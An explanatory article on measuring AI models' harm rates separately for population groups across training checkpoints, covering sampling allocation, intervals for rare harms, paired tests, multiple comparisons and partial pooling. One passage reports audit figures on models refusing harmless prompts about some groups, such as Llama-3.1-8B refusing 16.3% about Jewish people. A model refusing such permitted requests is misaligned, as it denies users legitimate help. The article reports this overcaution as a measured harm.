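# Measuring an AI model's harms by population group during training

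## Harm rates by group, training checkpoint and model size

Disaggregated evaluation measures an AI model's performance, or the harm it does, separately for each group of people instead of as one average. Developers can apply it to a finished product and to the copies of a model that they save during training. Separate rates are useful mainly because the average can fall while the rate for a smaller group rises. Suppose a developer tests a model with 10,000 prompts, of which 9,000 concern group A and 1,000 concern group B. At one saved copy, 4% of the answers in each group are harmful, which makes 360 harmful answers about A and 40 about B. At the next saved copy, A's rate is 2% (180 answers) and B's is 6% (60 answers). The total has dropped from 400 to 240, so the average harm rate has fallen from 4% to 2.4%, but B's rate has risen by half. With A at 2%, B's rate could climb to 22% before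 the average returned to 4%.

### The quantity to estimate

A harm rate is the share of a model's outputs or decisions, in a stated set of cases, that meet a stated definition of harm. To follow it by group through training, one has to index it three ways:

h(g, c, s) = the probability that an output meets the definition of harm, when the case belongs to group g and the output comes from checkpoint c of a model of scale s.

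A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Scale is the size of the training run, which developers measure in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), tokens (the word fragments the model learns from) or computation. The notation extends the one used for a single finished system in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024). The target there for group a is μ_a = m(D_a), where m is the metric and D_a is the distribution of all cases in the group. A tester has only a sample from D_a, and the direct estimate is the same metric computed on only that group's sampled cases.

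In the opening example, h rises by 2 percentage points for group B between checkpoints and falls by 2 for group A, so a gap of 4 points opens where there was none. B's rate is now three times A's. Whether a report gives the difference or the ratio matters because a small absolute gap can be a tenfold relative one, as *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) points out. The paper also cites a warning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that readers become less sensitive to differences between numbers close to 100%. If the developer had reported the rate of harmless answers instead, B's rate would have gone from 96% to 94%, which looks like a very small change.

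The average also needs a definition, because it depends on how much weight each group gets. In the example, the average falls to 2.4% when weighted by prompts but is 4% at both checkpoints when every group gets equal weight. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) treats the weighting as a choice to fix before looking at results. It compares models on a 57-subject test of general knowledge under three sets of weights: equal for every subject, proportional to the number of questions, and tilted towards science. The scores changed with the weights, but the ranking of the models did not. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term "target substitution" for cases where nobody fixes the target and an easier quantity replaces the one that mattered. Using an overall harm rate in place of h(B, c, s) is a fair example.

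Two other parts of the definition, the "stated set of cases" and the yes-or-no form of the harm definition, can also cause errors that nobody notices. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) notes that evaluators often build a test set in advance and treat it as the whole population of interest. A rate estimated that way describes those prompts, not whatever people will type once the model is public. A yes-or-no measure can also hide changes during training. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (2025) followed a small language model, Pythia-160m, on items whose right answer was "female". Accuracy stayed near zero throughout training, while a finer measure, the average rank, rose until about step 85,000, fell until about step 100,000 and then rose again.

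### Checkpoints, training stages and why developers measure early

Language models are trained in several stages, each starting from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes these stages in detail. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of web text, code and scientific writing. The model gets most of its knowledge in this stage, which also takes most of the computation. Mid-training continues the same task on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text. The largest K2-Horizon model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pre-training and then about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and uses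 the term for any phase between pre-training and what follows it.

Training after pretraining shapes a model's behaviour more than its knowledge. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example responses to instructions. In reinforcement learning, it attempts a task, a program or another model scores its attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Preference optimisation uses people's choices between alternative answers. Developers can train a reward model on those choices and then run reinforcement learning against it, as *Beyond Static Models* (2026) describes. They can also train the language model directly on the choices, which *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) classes as a method without reinforcement learning. Textbook accounts put supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning and preference optimisation, but developers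 vary the order. K2-Horizon's developers trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and did the supervised fine-tuning last.

Knowing the training stage at which a harm rate changed helps narrow down the cause. If B's rate rises between two checkpoints within pre-training, the possible causes are the data and the learning schedule, because the objective has stayed the same. If it rises between mid-training and preference optimisation, the cause is harder to isolate, because the data, the objective and the influence of human raters have all changed.

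Comparisons across model sizes can also be confounded by differences in training data. The K2-Horizon models range from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters, but the smallest was pre-trained on about 5 trillion tokens and four of the others on 22 trillion. A difference in harm between the smallest model and a larger one could therefore come from size or from data. Those four models share one corpus and one training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of size much better. The developers released 380 checkpoints across the six models, so outsiders can make these measurements too.

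Outsiders usually cannot test a model during training. Barocas and colleagues observe that most well-known disaggregated evaluations came from researchers and journalists who tested products already on sale and could do little more than feed in inputs and record outputs. A development team can test before release, knows how its system fits together, and is better placed to act on what it finds. If group B's harm rate rises at a checkpoint, the team can return to the previous one, examine the data the model was trained on between the two, and change the data or the objective before continuing. The K2-Horizon developers did this for capabilities, evaluating the model throughout training and using the results to adjust later data and training.

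Adding training data about a group that is doing badly does not always help. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share of the training data was crucial to the group's results in some cases and made no difference in others. Measuring harms early in training gives the developer time to try something else if more data does not work.

### Kinds of harm

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) sorted the harms described in 172 articles and frameworks into five categories. They caution that the categories overlap and that one system can cause several kinds of harm at once. Three of the categories are suited to counting harms case by case.

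Allocative harm is the unequal distribution of opportunities or resources. Herlihy and colleagues use the example of a hospital that refers patients to extra care after discharge if a model predicts that they will soon be readmitted. For each group, an evaluator can measure the share of patients whom the system refers and the share of readmitted patients whom it failed to refer. A group can fare well on one measure and badly on the other.

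Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others. In speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words the system substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the true transcript. Barocas and colleagues cite a test in which five commercial systems made far more of these errors for Black speakers than for white speakers.

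Representational harm includes stereotyped and demeaning content. In an example from Shelby and colleagues, online searches for names associated with Black people brought up a greater share of advertisements containing the word "arrest" than searches for names associated with white people.

Unequal protection against abuse is another harm that matters particularly for chatbots. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on safety prompts and used AI judges to label the answers. One model, Airavata, produced unsafe output for 9.0% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group in the audit. Llama-3.1-8B's rate of unsafe output was at most 0.2% for the groups the paper lists, but it refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Across the 21 models, unsafe output and refusal of harmless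 prompts were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so a developer who tracks only unsafe answers could miss a model that refuses harmless prompts about some groups.

These harm rates all count a model's outputs, not injuries to people. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures from 257 papers on AI ethics. A quarter of the measures concerned allocation, 13.1% representation and 6.7% quality of service. It found no case in which anyone had traced a measurement on one component of a system to a harm that users later experienced. Developers can still act on the rates as warning signs, but a rise from 4% to 6% in harmful answers does not show how many people were harmed.

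### Three meanings of "group"

The group in a harm rate can be the people a text is about, the people who use the system, or the people who judge its output. Suppose a man of 30 asks a chatbot whether his mother should still be driving, and a woman of 60 later rates the answer for the developer. A "harm rate for women" might include this case because the mother or the rater is a woman, or leave it out because the user is a man. Al Hasan and Biswas split their results by the people the prompts were about, while the speech recognition test split them by user.

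If a developer changes the pool of raters between two checkpoints, the measured harm rate for a group can change even if the model's behavior has not. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, found a similar effect in content moderation. They took the ratings that 16,221 US respondents had given to 102,463 social media comments and simulated moderation by teams with different demographics. For each comment, the recorded judgment of one randomly chosen team member decided whether it stayed up. When the teams matched the US population, moderation removed 17.5% of the toxicity that women perceived and 14.9% of what men perceived. When the teams matched Reddit's mostly male moderators, the figures were 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men. These results come from simulations, not from any platform.

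### Where the practice came from

Public health agencies have long published rates of death and disease by age and sex, because a single national figure can hide a worsening rate in one group. Barocas and colleagues cite a parallel from drug regulation, where the US Food and Drug Administration requires clinical trial results to be reported by race, gender and age. Researchers on face recognition have split their results since the early 2000s, mostly by race, gender, age and conditions such as pose and lighting.

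The study that made the practice widely known was Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. They tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, using official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rates, in per cent, were these:

| Program | Everyone | Women | Darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
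|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 20.8 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 34.5 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 20.3 | 22.4 | 34.7 | 0.3 |

Intersectional groups, which are defined by two or more attributes at once, are needed because neither the column for women nor the one for darker-skinned people shows how the programs did on darker-skinned women. Image quality could have affected the comparison, since the European portraits tended to be sharper. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated it on the 437 South African portraits alone, where image quality was consistent, and all three programs still did worst on darker-skinned women.

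Herlihy and colleagues credit the term "disaggregated evaluation" to a 2021 paper by Barocas and colleagues, though that paper cites earlier work for the practice. Its main contribution is a list of the choices an evaluator makes, knowingly or not: what the goal is, who runs the evaluation and when, whether to test a whole system or one component, whether to test in a laboratory or where the system is used, which groups to compare, which other factors to account for, where the data come from, which metric to use, how to analyse the results, and how much to publish.

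Some of these choices determine how much a result can prove. A confirmatory evaluation states its hypothesis beforehand and needs plenty of data on every group, in roughly equal amounts. Barocas and colleagues judge that most of the famous evaluations were exploratory, which means they can suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. Confounding by other factors is a common problem. NIST found that face recognition systems more often failed to match two photographs of the same person if that person was Asian, but noted that the time elapsed between the photographs also differed between groups and might explain the gap.

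The list applies only partly here because Barocas and colleagues wrote about differences in performance, set aside stereotyping and demeaning output, and assumed that evaluators know the right answer for each case. Harmful text often has no right answer apart from what raters say.

### Few observations and unstable definitions

Herlihy and colleagues tested their hospital example on records of 5,000 patients with diabetes. Of these, 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. With six cases, a single error moves the direct estimate by 17 percentage points. Of the 32 groups formed by combining gender, age band and race or ethnicity, 8 had fewer than 10 patients and nearly half had fewer than 25. The variance of a direct estimate is typically inversely proportional to the number of cases, so these small groups get the least reliable rates, and evaluators often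 drop them or merge them into "other". Herlihy and colleagues instead built a method that draws on information from related groups.

The other difficulty, which unlimited data would not remove, is deciding who belongs to each group. Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type because racial categories differ between countries and change over time, but they still had to assign each politician to one of two genders based on name, title and appearance. The same person can fall into different groups depending on whether researchers use official records, self-description or a guess from a photograph, and researchers disagree about which to use. Among the diabetes patients, the "over 80" age band was also a choice. A lower cutoff would include more Hispanic women and give a steadier rate, but the rate would describe a different group of people.

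## Drawing the sample and reading small groups

Herlihy and colleagues had only six elderly Hispanic women in their data, because hospital records include only the patients a hospital treated. A developer who tests a model on prompts can instead choose how many prompts concern each group. Survey statisticians call this stratified sampling, in which they divide the population into strata, here one for each group, and draw a separate random sample from each. The sample sizes largely determine which rates the evaluation can measure and which changes it will miss.

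### Dividing the cases among groups

Take one checkpoint of one model. Let W_g be the share of all cases that belong to group g, h_g the group's harm rate and n_g the number of its cases in the sample. The direct estimate ĥ_g is the harmful share of those n_g cases. The estimate of the overall rate weights the group estimates by their population shares:

ĥ = Σ W_g ĥ_g, with variance Σ W_g² σ_g² / n_g, where σ_g² = h_g(1 − h_g).

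A single group's estimate has variance σ_g²/n_g. (Both formulas leave out a correction that matters only when the sample takes in a large part of the population.)

There are three standard rules for dividing n cases among G groups. Proportional allocation gives each group its population share, n_g = nW_g. Equal allocation gives each group n/G cases. Neyman allocation makes n_g proportional to W_gσ_g, which minimizes the variance of the estimated overall rate for that n. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, also tried a compromise in which n_g is proportional to the square root of the group's size.

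Suppose group A makes up 95% of cases and has a harm rate of 2%, group B makes up 5% and has a rate of 6%, and the developer can pay for 2,000 human labels. The standard errors, in percentage points, are then:

| Allocation | Cases in A | Cases in B | Error for A | Error for B | Error for overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1,900 | 100 | 0.32 | 2.37 | 0.33 |
| Neyman | 1,836 | 164 | 0.33 | 1.85 | 0.32 |
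| Square root | 1,627 | 373 | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.34 |
| Equal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Neyman allocation estimates the overall rate most precisely, by a small margin, and leaves B with 164 cases. The 4-point gap between the groups has a standard error of 2.4 points under proportional allocation and 0.9 under equal allocation, so a proportional sample would fail to detect a threefold difference in harm more often than not. The square-root rule looks like a good choice for a developer who needs both figures, because it roughly halves the standard error for B compared with proportional allocation and adds almost nothing to the error of the overall rate.

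Equal allocation oversamples B, and the overall rate then needs weights. Each case's weight is its group's population share divided by its sample share, which is 0.95/0.5 = 1.9 for A and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 for B. Without the weights, the average would be 4% instead of the correct 2.2%. Unequal weights also waste information. The design effect is the variance under the actual design divided by the variance under a simple random sample of the same size, and for unequal weights a common approximation is

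n Σw² / (Σw)² = (1.9² + 0.1²) / 2 = 1.81.

Dividing 2,000 by 1.81 gives an effective sample size of 1,105, meaning the 2,000 cases estimate the overall rate about as well as 1,105 cases drawn at random. The 1.81 is an approximation that assumes outcomes vary equally in both groups. If the groups' rates are 2% and 6%, the correct divisor is about 1.66.

When harms are rare, stratifying makes the estimate of the overall rate only slightly more precise. *Sampling via Gaussian Mixture Approximations* (2025) restates the textbook theorem that proportional allocation has a smaller variance than simple random sampling, but in this example the reduction is less than half a percent. Liu and colleagues got a larger improvement by choosing different strata. They sorted 3,000 general-knowledge questions into five bands by how much a small model's repeated answers disagreed, then estimated a larger model's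 error rate from 50 to 800 labels. As a share of the average squared error under simple random sampling, the error was 91.4% with proportional allocation, 90.9% with equal allocation, 86.3% with the square-root rule and 83.7% with an approximate Neyman rule. They were estimating a single overall score, so the result doesn't support using Neyman allocation to measure groups.

Neyman allocation also requires σ_g before any labelling. Evaluators usually guess it from an AI judge's scores, but the guess can be badly off when the judge is confident and mistaken. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), one stratum had scores close to 1, so the rule cut its quota from 25 labels to five, although human verdicts there still varied a good deal. Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026), in *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, found that Neyman allocation took more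 labels with a judge that was 99.9% accurate than with one that was only 93.3% accurate. When the judge is confident about a prompt, the rule rarely picks it, and a rarely picked prompt carries a very large weight. A single unexpected verdict could then swing the whole estimate, and a valid test has to allow for that even if it never happens. In a harm evaluation, a judge that confidently misreads one group's dialect would leave that group with too few human labels, unless every group has a fixed minimum.

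### Random selection within each group

All these formulas assume a probability sample, in which every case had a known, non-zero chance of selection. If the chances differ, the evaluator can correct for them by dividing each labelled outcome y_i by its selection probability π_i, which gives the Horvitz–Thompson estimate (1/N_g) Σ y_i/π_i for a group of N_g cases. The evaluator can't make this correction without knowing the selection probabilities.

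Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, showed what happens when an analysis ignores unequal selection chances. They used PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people rated 68,371 responses from 21 language models. Each participant's opening prompt went to up to four models, and the participant scored every response from 1 to 100 and chose one model to continue with. Kawano and colleagues treated the dataset as the whole population, so they knew the true average rating in each of 63 categories (21 models by three types of conversation). They then drew samples in which a response the participant had chosen was 0.54 times as likely to be sampled as one the participant had rejected, and analysed them as if the sampling had been random.

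Participants had rated chosen responses 81.7 on average and the others 54.1, so the estimates were too low. In 100 repetitions at each sample size, the bias persisted as the sample grew, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Yet the correlation between a response's rating and its selection was only about 0.03 in absolute value, and the resulting bias was typical of a volunteer online panel.

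A harm rate behaves the same way. If 6% of group B's answers are harmful and harmful answers are twice as likely as harmless ones to reach a labeller, the expected estimate is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.94), or 11.3%. With 100 labels, a typical 95% interval runs from about 5% to 18%, which includes the true 6%. With 1,000 labels, the interval narrows around the wrong estimate, to about 9% to 13%, and excludes the true rate.

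Using an AI judge does not remove the bias from skewed labels. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects a judge's scores with a few human labels, estimates its correction from those same skewed labels. In PRISM, the judge's scores barely reflected what drove the selection. They differed by about 5 points between chosen and rejected responses, while the participants' own ratings differed by about 28. This kind of selection can also create a false gap between groups if users in one group complain more than others and complaints decide which answers get labelled.

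### Intervals for rare harms

If none of 50 randomly chosen answers about a group is harmful, the true harm rate could still be near 6%. With a true rate of r, the chance of that result is (1 − r)^50, which is 5% when r is 5.8%. For n answers with none harmful, this upper limit is roughly 3/n, so showing that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 answers with none harmful.

The usual 95% interval misrepresents the uncertainty when a small group has few or no observed harms. It is the estimated harm rate ĥ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(ĥ(1 − ĥ)/n) and n is the number of cases. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many cases approximately follows a normal curve. When ĥ is zero, the standard error is also zero and the interval shrinks to a point. With one harm in 50 cases, the interval extends below zero, which is impossible for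 a rate.

There are three common replacements. The Wilson interval keeps every candidate rate h that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, calculating the standard error from h instead of from the observed share. With z = 1.96, its limits are

[ĥ + z²/2n ± z√(ĥ(1 − ĥ)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

The exact or Clopper–Pearson interval uses binomial probabilities directly and covers the truth at least 95% of the time, usually more, which makes it wide. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all rates as equally likely. After x harms in n cases it takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + x, 1 + n − x) distribution. In per cent, the four methods give:

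| Harms | Normal | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 7.1 | 0 to 7.1 | 0.0 to 7.0 |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.4 to 10.5 | 0.1 to 10.6 | 0.5 to 10.4 |
| 10 of 200 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 2.7 to 9.0 | 2.4 to 9.0 | 2.8 to 9.0 |

(The upper limit for 0 of 50 is 7.1% here, not 5.8%, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on 80,000 simulated evaluations of between 3 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the normal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed data, also fell short of 95%. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals did well even at the smallest sizes. Bowyer and colleagues recommend those two and consider the exact interval too wide. Their simulated rates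 were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the normal interval's coverage is lower than 92.5% for rare harms. At a true rate of 2%, a sample of 100 contains no harms 13% of the time, and the normal interval contains the true rate about 87% of the time.

The choice of interval method matters much less when events are plentiful. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) includes an example with 264 successes out of 300, for which the normal method gives an interval of 84.3% to 91.7% and Wilson's gives 83.8% to 91.2%. Bowyer and colleagues accept that normal intervals work with thousands of cases but decline to name a cutoff. They also point out that a large test made up of different sub-tasks is not a large sample for any one sub-task, and the same is true of population groups.

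The simple intervals all assume that prompts are independent. Harm tests often fill one template with many names or situations, and a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on others. If 200 prompts come from 20 templates of ten prompts each, and outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 and the effective sample size is about 71. Bowyer and colleagues simulated such clusters and found that only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage at every sample size. The normal interval with the standard adjustment for clusters failed when samples were small.

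### How many cases a gap requires

The usual planning target is 80% power, meaning that a study would find a true gap of a stated size four times out of five when testing at the 5% level. For two groups of equal size, the approximate number of cases needed in each is

n = 7.85 × [h₁(1 − h₁) + h₂(1 − h₂)] / (h₁ − h₂)²,

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)². Telling 2% from 4% takes 7.85 × 0.058/0.0004, or about 1,140 cases per group. Telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,800.

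A developer that already has a sample can use the same formula to find the minimum detectable difference. With 200 cases in each group and a rate of 2% in the first, a study would usually detect a difference only if the rate in the second were about 8% or higher. A finding of "no significant difference" between two groups of 200 is therefore compatible with one group suffering two or even three times as much harm as the other. Extra data on the majority group help only up to a point. Even if the developer knew A's rate of 2% exactly, it would need about 750 cases from B to detect a rate of 4%.

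### Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts

A developer can get by with fewer labels by running both checkpoints on the same prompts. Some prompts provoke harmful answers more easily than others, and comparing the checkpoints on each prompt removes that source of variation. The paired data also require a different test. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document-classification dataset, calls the ordinary test for two independent proportions invalid and less powerful for paired data, and uses McNemar's exact test instead.

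Suppose a developer has 200 prompts about one group. The earlier checkpoint gives 10 harmful answers and the later one gives 4, so the rate has fallen from 5% to 2%. Prompt by prompt, 8 answers changed from harmful to harmless, 2 changed from harmless to harmful, 2 were harmful both times and 188 were harmless both times. The 190 unchanged prompts drop out of the test, because they contain no information about which checkpoint is better, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) explains in a comparison of two models on Yiddish. If training had made no difference, each of the 10 changed prompts would have been equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

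2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 0.109.

A p-value of 0.11 does not establish that the harm rate fell, even though the measured rate dropped by more than half. The p-value cannot be calculated from the totals alone. If 6 prompts had improved and none had worsened, the totals would still have been 10 and 4, but the p-value would have been 2/2⁶ = 0.03. Developers therefore need to keep the result for every prompt, not just the rate at each checkpoint.

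At least six answers must change between checkpoints for a difference to reach the 5% level, because five changes in the same direction give p = 0.06. A group with five harmful answers at the first checkpoint therefore can't show a significant improvement, even if the later checkpoint eliminates all five. A similar problem appears in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), where a new prompt raised the number of flawed items that the model Fable 5.1 rejected from 15 of 20 to 18 of 20. The model newly rejected four items and stopped rejecting one, so p was 0.38, and the 95% interval for the change ran from −7 to +37 percentage points.

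If the pattern in the harm example is real, with 4% of prompts improving and 1% worsening, a study that uses the same prompts at both checkpoints needs roughly 430 of them for 80% power. A study that uses separate prompts would need about 585 at each checkpoint. Some answers may change for reasons unrelated to training, because many models can answer the same prompt differently when given it twice. Running one checkpoint twice on the same prompts shows how often this happens.

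A widening gap between two groups is harder to establish than a change in one group. If the prompts for A and B are independent, the variance of the change in the gap is the sum of the variances of the two groups' changes. A significant rise for B and a non-significant rise for A do not show that B's rate rose by more.

### Hundreds of comparisons

A developer who tests 30 groups at each of 20 checkpoints against a common starting point makes 600 comparisons. Even if training had changed nothing, testing at the 5% level would produce about 30 false alarms, or somewhat fewer with exact tests on rare harms, since those tests are conservative. The false alarms will tend to come in runs that are easy to mistake for trends, because neighbouring checkpoints behave alike and all checkpoints are compared with the same starting point.

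The easiest remedy is to name the important groups and checkpoints before looking at the results. *FutureBench* (2026), a renewable test of how models handle text that conflicts with their knowledge, names a single comparison as its primary test and labels the rest exploratory. *Calculation and rejection diverge* reports two sets of p-values, one corrected for its 28 planned tests and one for all 40 tests. The drawback of naming groups in advance is that the harm may turn up in a group nobody thought of.

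Correcting for all 600 comparisons avoids that blind spot but requires much stronger evidence. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which gives 0.000083. At least 15 prompts in a group would then have to change, all in the same direction. Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict, because it limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the reported changes, usually to 5%. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth value is no more than 0.05k/m, and reports the first k changes. If 20 of 600 results qualify, the 20th p-value can be as high as about 0.0017. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) applied this procedure to 408 paired comparisons, most with 500 prompts each.

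For monitoring harms, a screen followed by a confirmation seems better than either correction alone. The developer flags suspicious groups with a lenient threshold, writes or draws fresh prompts for those groups, and runs both checkpoints again. If the screen flags five groups, the confirmation needs five tests instead of 600. Fresh prompts also give a fairer estimate of a change that stood out among hundreds, which is probably smaller than it looked. They can reveal whether adjusting the training data in response to one set of prompts improved the model only on those prompts. The developer can always run these tests on saved checkpoints, unlike a public health agency, which cannot resurvey last year's population.

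The risk of a false alarm also rises above 5% if the developer checks one comparison repeatedly as labels come in and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05. Zhou and colleagues avoid this with a test based on betting. The developer starts with a notional stake of 1, bets against the hypothesis of no change at every label, and rejects the hypothesis when the stake reaches 1/α. If the hypothesis is true, no bet is favourable, and the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α, no matter when the developer stops. Their full method combines four such tests to decide whether a model update improved accuracy, worsened it or left it within a set tolerance. This controls the error for a single update, so a developer testing 30 groups would still need one of the corrections above.

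### Official rules for small numbers

Health statisticians have long had to decide which small-group figures are fit to print. The US National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS) applies the rules set out by Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, which rest on the exact interval:

| Condition | Action |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 30 cases, counted either directly or as an effective sample size | Suppress |
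| 95% interval at least 30 percentage points wide | Suppress |
| Interval between 5 and 30 points wide, and wider than 130% of the estimate | Suppress |
| No events, but the other conditions met | Send to a reviewer |
| Interval no more than 5 points wide, with at least one event | Publish |

Surveys with complex designs must also estimate the variance itself reliably enough. In its report *Health, United States*, CDC prints an asterisk in place of an unreliable percentage.

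*Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023) describes separate standards for rates such as deaths per 100,000 people. A rate needs at least 10 events and an interval no wider than 160% of the estimate. The previous minimum for births and deaths was 20 events.

One of the 2017 examples shows that the wording of a measure can affect whether NCHS would publish it. A national survey found elevated blood pressure in 2.0% of 447 non-Hispanic Black children. The survey's design reduced the effective sample size to 145, and the interval ran from 0.3% to 6.4%. That width is about three times the estimate, so NCHS would suppress the figure. The share without elevated blood pressure, 98.0%, has an interval of the same width, but it is narrow relative to the estimate, and NCHS would publish the figure with a footnote. A developer could likewise fail the standard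 with a harm rate and pass it with the rate of harmless answers.

The rules can also hide a rise in harm. In the example of 200 prompts, the exact interval for 10 harms is 6.6 points wide, which is 132% of the estimate, so the 5% rate just fails. The interval for 4 harms is 4.5 points wide, so the 2% rate passes. A group whose harm rate rose from 2% to 5% would therefore be dropped from the table when it most needed attention. NCHS designed the rules for large reports with no room for intervals, and it allows analysts to publish an unreliable figure with a footnote if they can justify it. Within a development team, printing every rate with its count and interval is safer than suppressing any.

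NCHS also suggests merging groups or combining several years to get steadier figures. For a model, the equivalent is combining neighbouring checkpoints. Five checkpoints tested on 200 prompts each give 1,000 answers, but if the prompts are the same every time, the answers are closely related and the effective sample size is well below 1,000. Combining also hides the timing of changes. If a group's rate is 2% at three checkpoints and 6% at the next two, the combined rate is 3.6%, and the developer can no longer see when the harm tripled or, if the checkpoints span two training stages, which stage was responsible. Combining is reasonable for describing a stretch of training in which the rate is already known to be stable. To find a change, the developer has to keep the checkpoints separate and get extra precision from more prompts or, through partial pooling, from other groups.

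## Estimating small groups with data from other groups

Partial pooling moves a group's direct estimate towards a value predicted from other groups, and moves it further when the group has few cases. For a group of 20 prompts, the result is biased but usually closer to the truth than the group's own harmful share. Survey statisticians use partial pooling for small area estimation, so named because the groups were originally towns and counties. Fay and Herriot developed the field's standard model in 1979 to estimate income per person in American places with fewer than 1,000 residents, where the census sample was too small to give reliable figures.

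### The weight on a group's own data

The Fay–Herriot model has two parts. In the first, a group's direct estimate ĥ_g equals its true rate h_g plus a random error. The variance of that error, d_g, is the sampling variance, which shrinks as the group's sample grows. In the second part, the true rate equals a predicted value m_g plus a deviation with variance σ², the between-group variance. The prediction can be the average of all groups or a regression on things the developer knows about each group. Together the two parts give

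pooled estimate = γ_g ĥ_g + (1 − γ_g) m_g, where γ_g = σ² / (σ² + d_g).

Suppose the average harm rate is 4% and true rates vary between groups with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, so σ² is 0.0004. One group shows 3 harms in 20 answers, a direct estimate of 15%. The sampling variance for 20 cases at the average rate is 0.04 × 0.96/20 = 0.00192. The group's own data therefore get a weight of 0.0004/0.00232, or 0.17, and the pooled estimate is 4% plus 0.17 times the 11-point difference, or 5.9%. A group with 60 harms in 400 has the same direct estimate but keeps much more of it:

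| Harms | Direct estimate | Sampling variance | Weight | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0.00192 | 0.17 | 3.3% |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 0.00192 | 0.17 | 5.9% |
| 60 of 400 | 15% | 0.000096 | 0.81 | 12.9% |

The sampling variance in this example comes from the average rate because a small group's own data give a poor estimate of its variance. A group with no harms in 20 would have an estimated variance of zero, so its weight would be 1 and its pooled estimate would be 0%. At a true rate of 4%, 44% of groups this size would show no harms. Kawano and colleagues had the same problem in a test with about 27 labels per group. When all of a group's labels agreed, they left that group out of the round's results. They also point out that both parts of the model are least reliable for the smallest groups, whose estimates depend on it most.

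The developer must also estimate σ². In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimate it by averaging (ĥ_g − m_g)² − d_g over all groups, which is the observed spread minus the part that sampling error explains. If the average is negative, they set the estimate to zero, and every group then gets its predicted value. The empirical Bayes method plugs estimates of σ² and m_g into the formula as though they were known. Kawano and colleagues use a fully Bayesian version, which averages over plausible values of σ².

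James–Stein estimation is an older method that moves every group's estimate towards a common value by the same proportion. James and Stein proved in 1961 that, with three or more groups and normally distributed errors of equal size, this lowers the expected total squared error whatever the true values are. The guarantee applies only to the total, so the expected error for a single group can still rise. Using the same proportion for every group also makes little sense when group sizes differ, because a group of 400 needs less adjustment than a group of 20.

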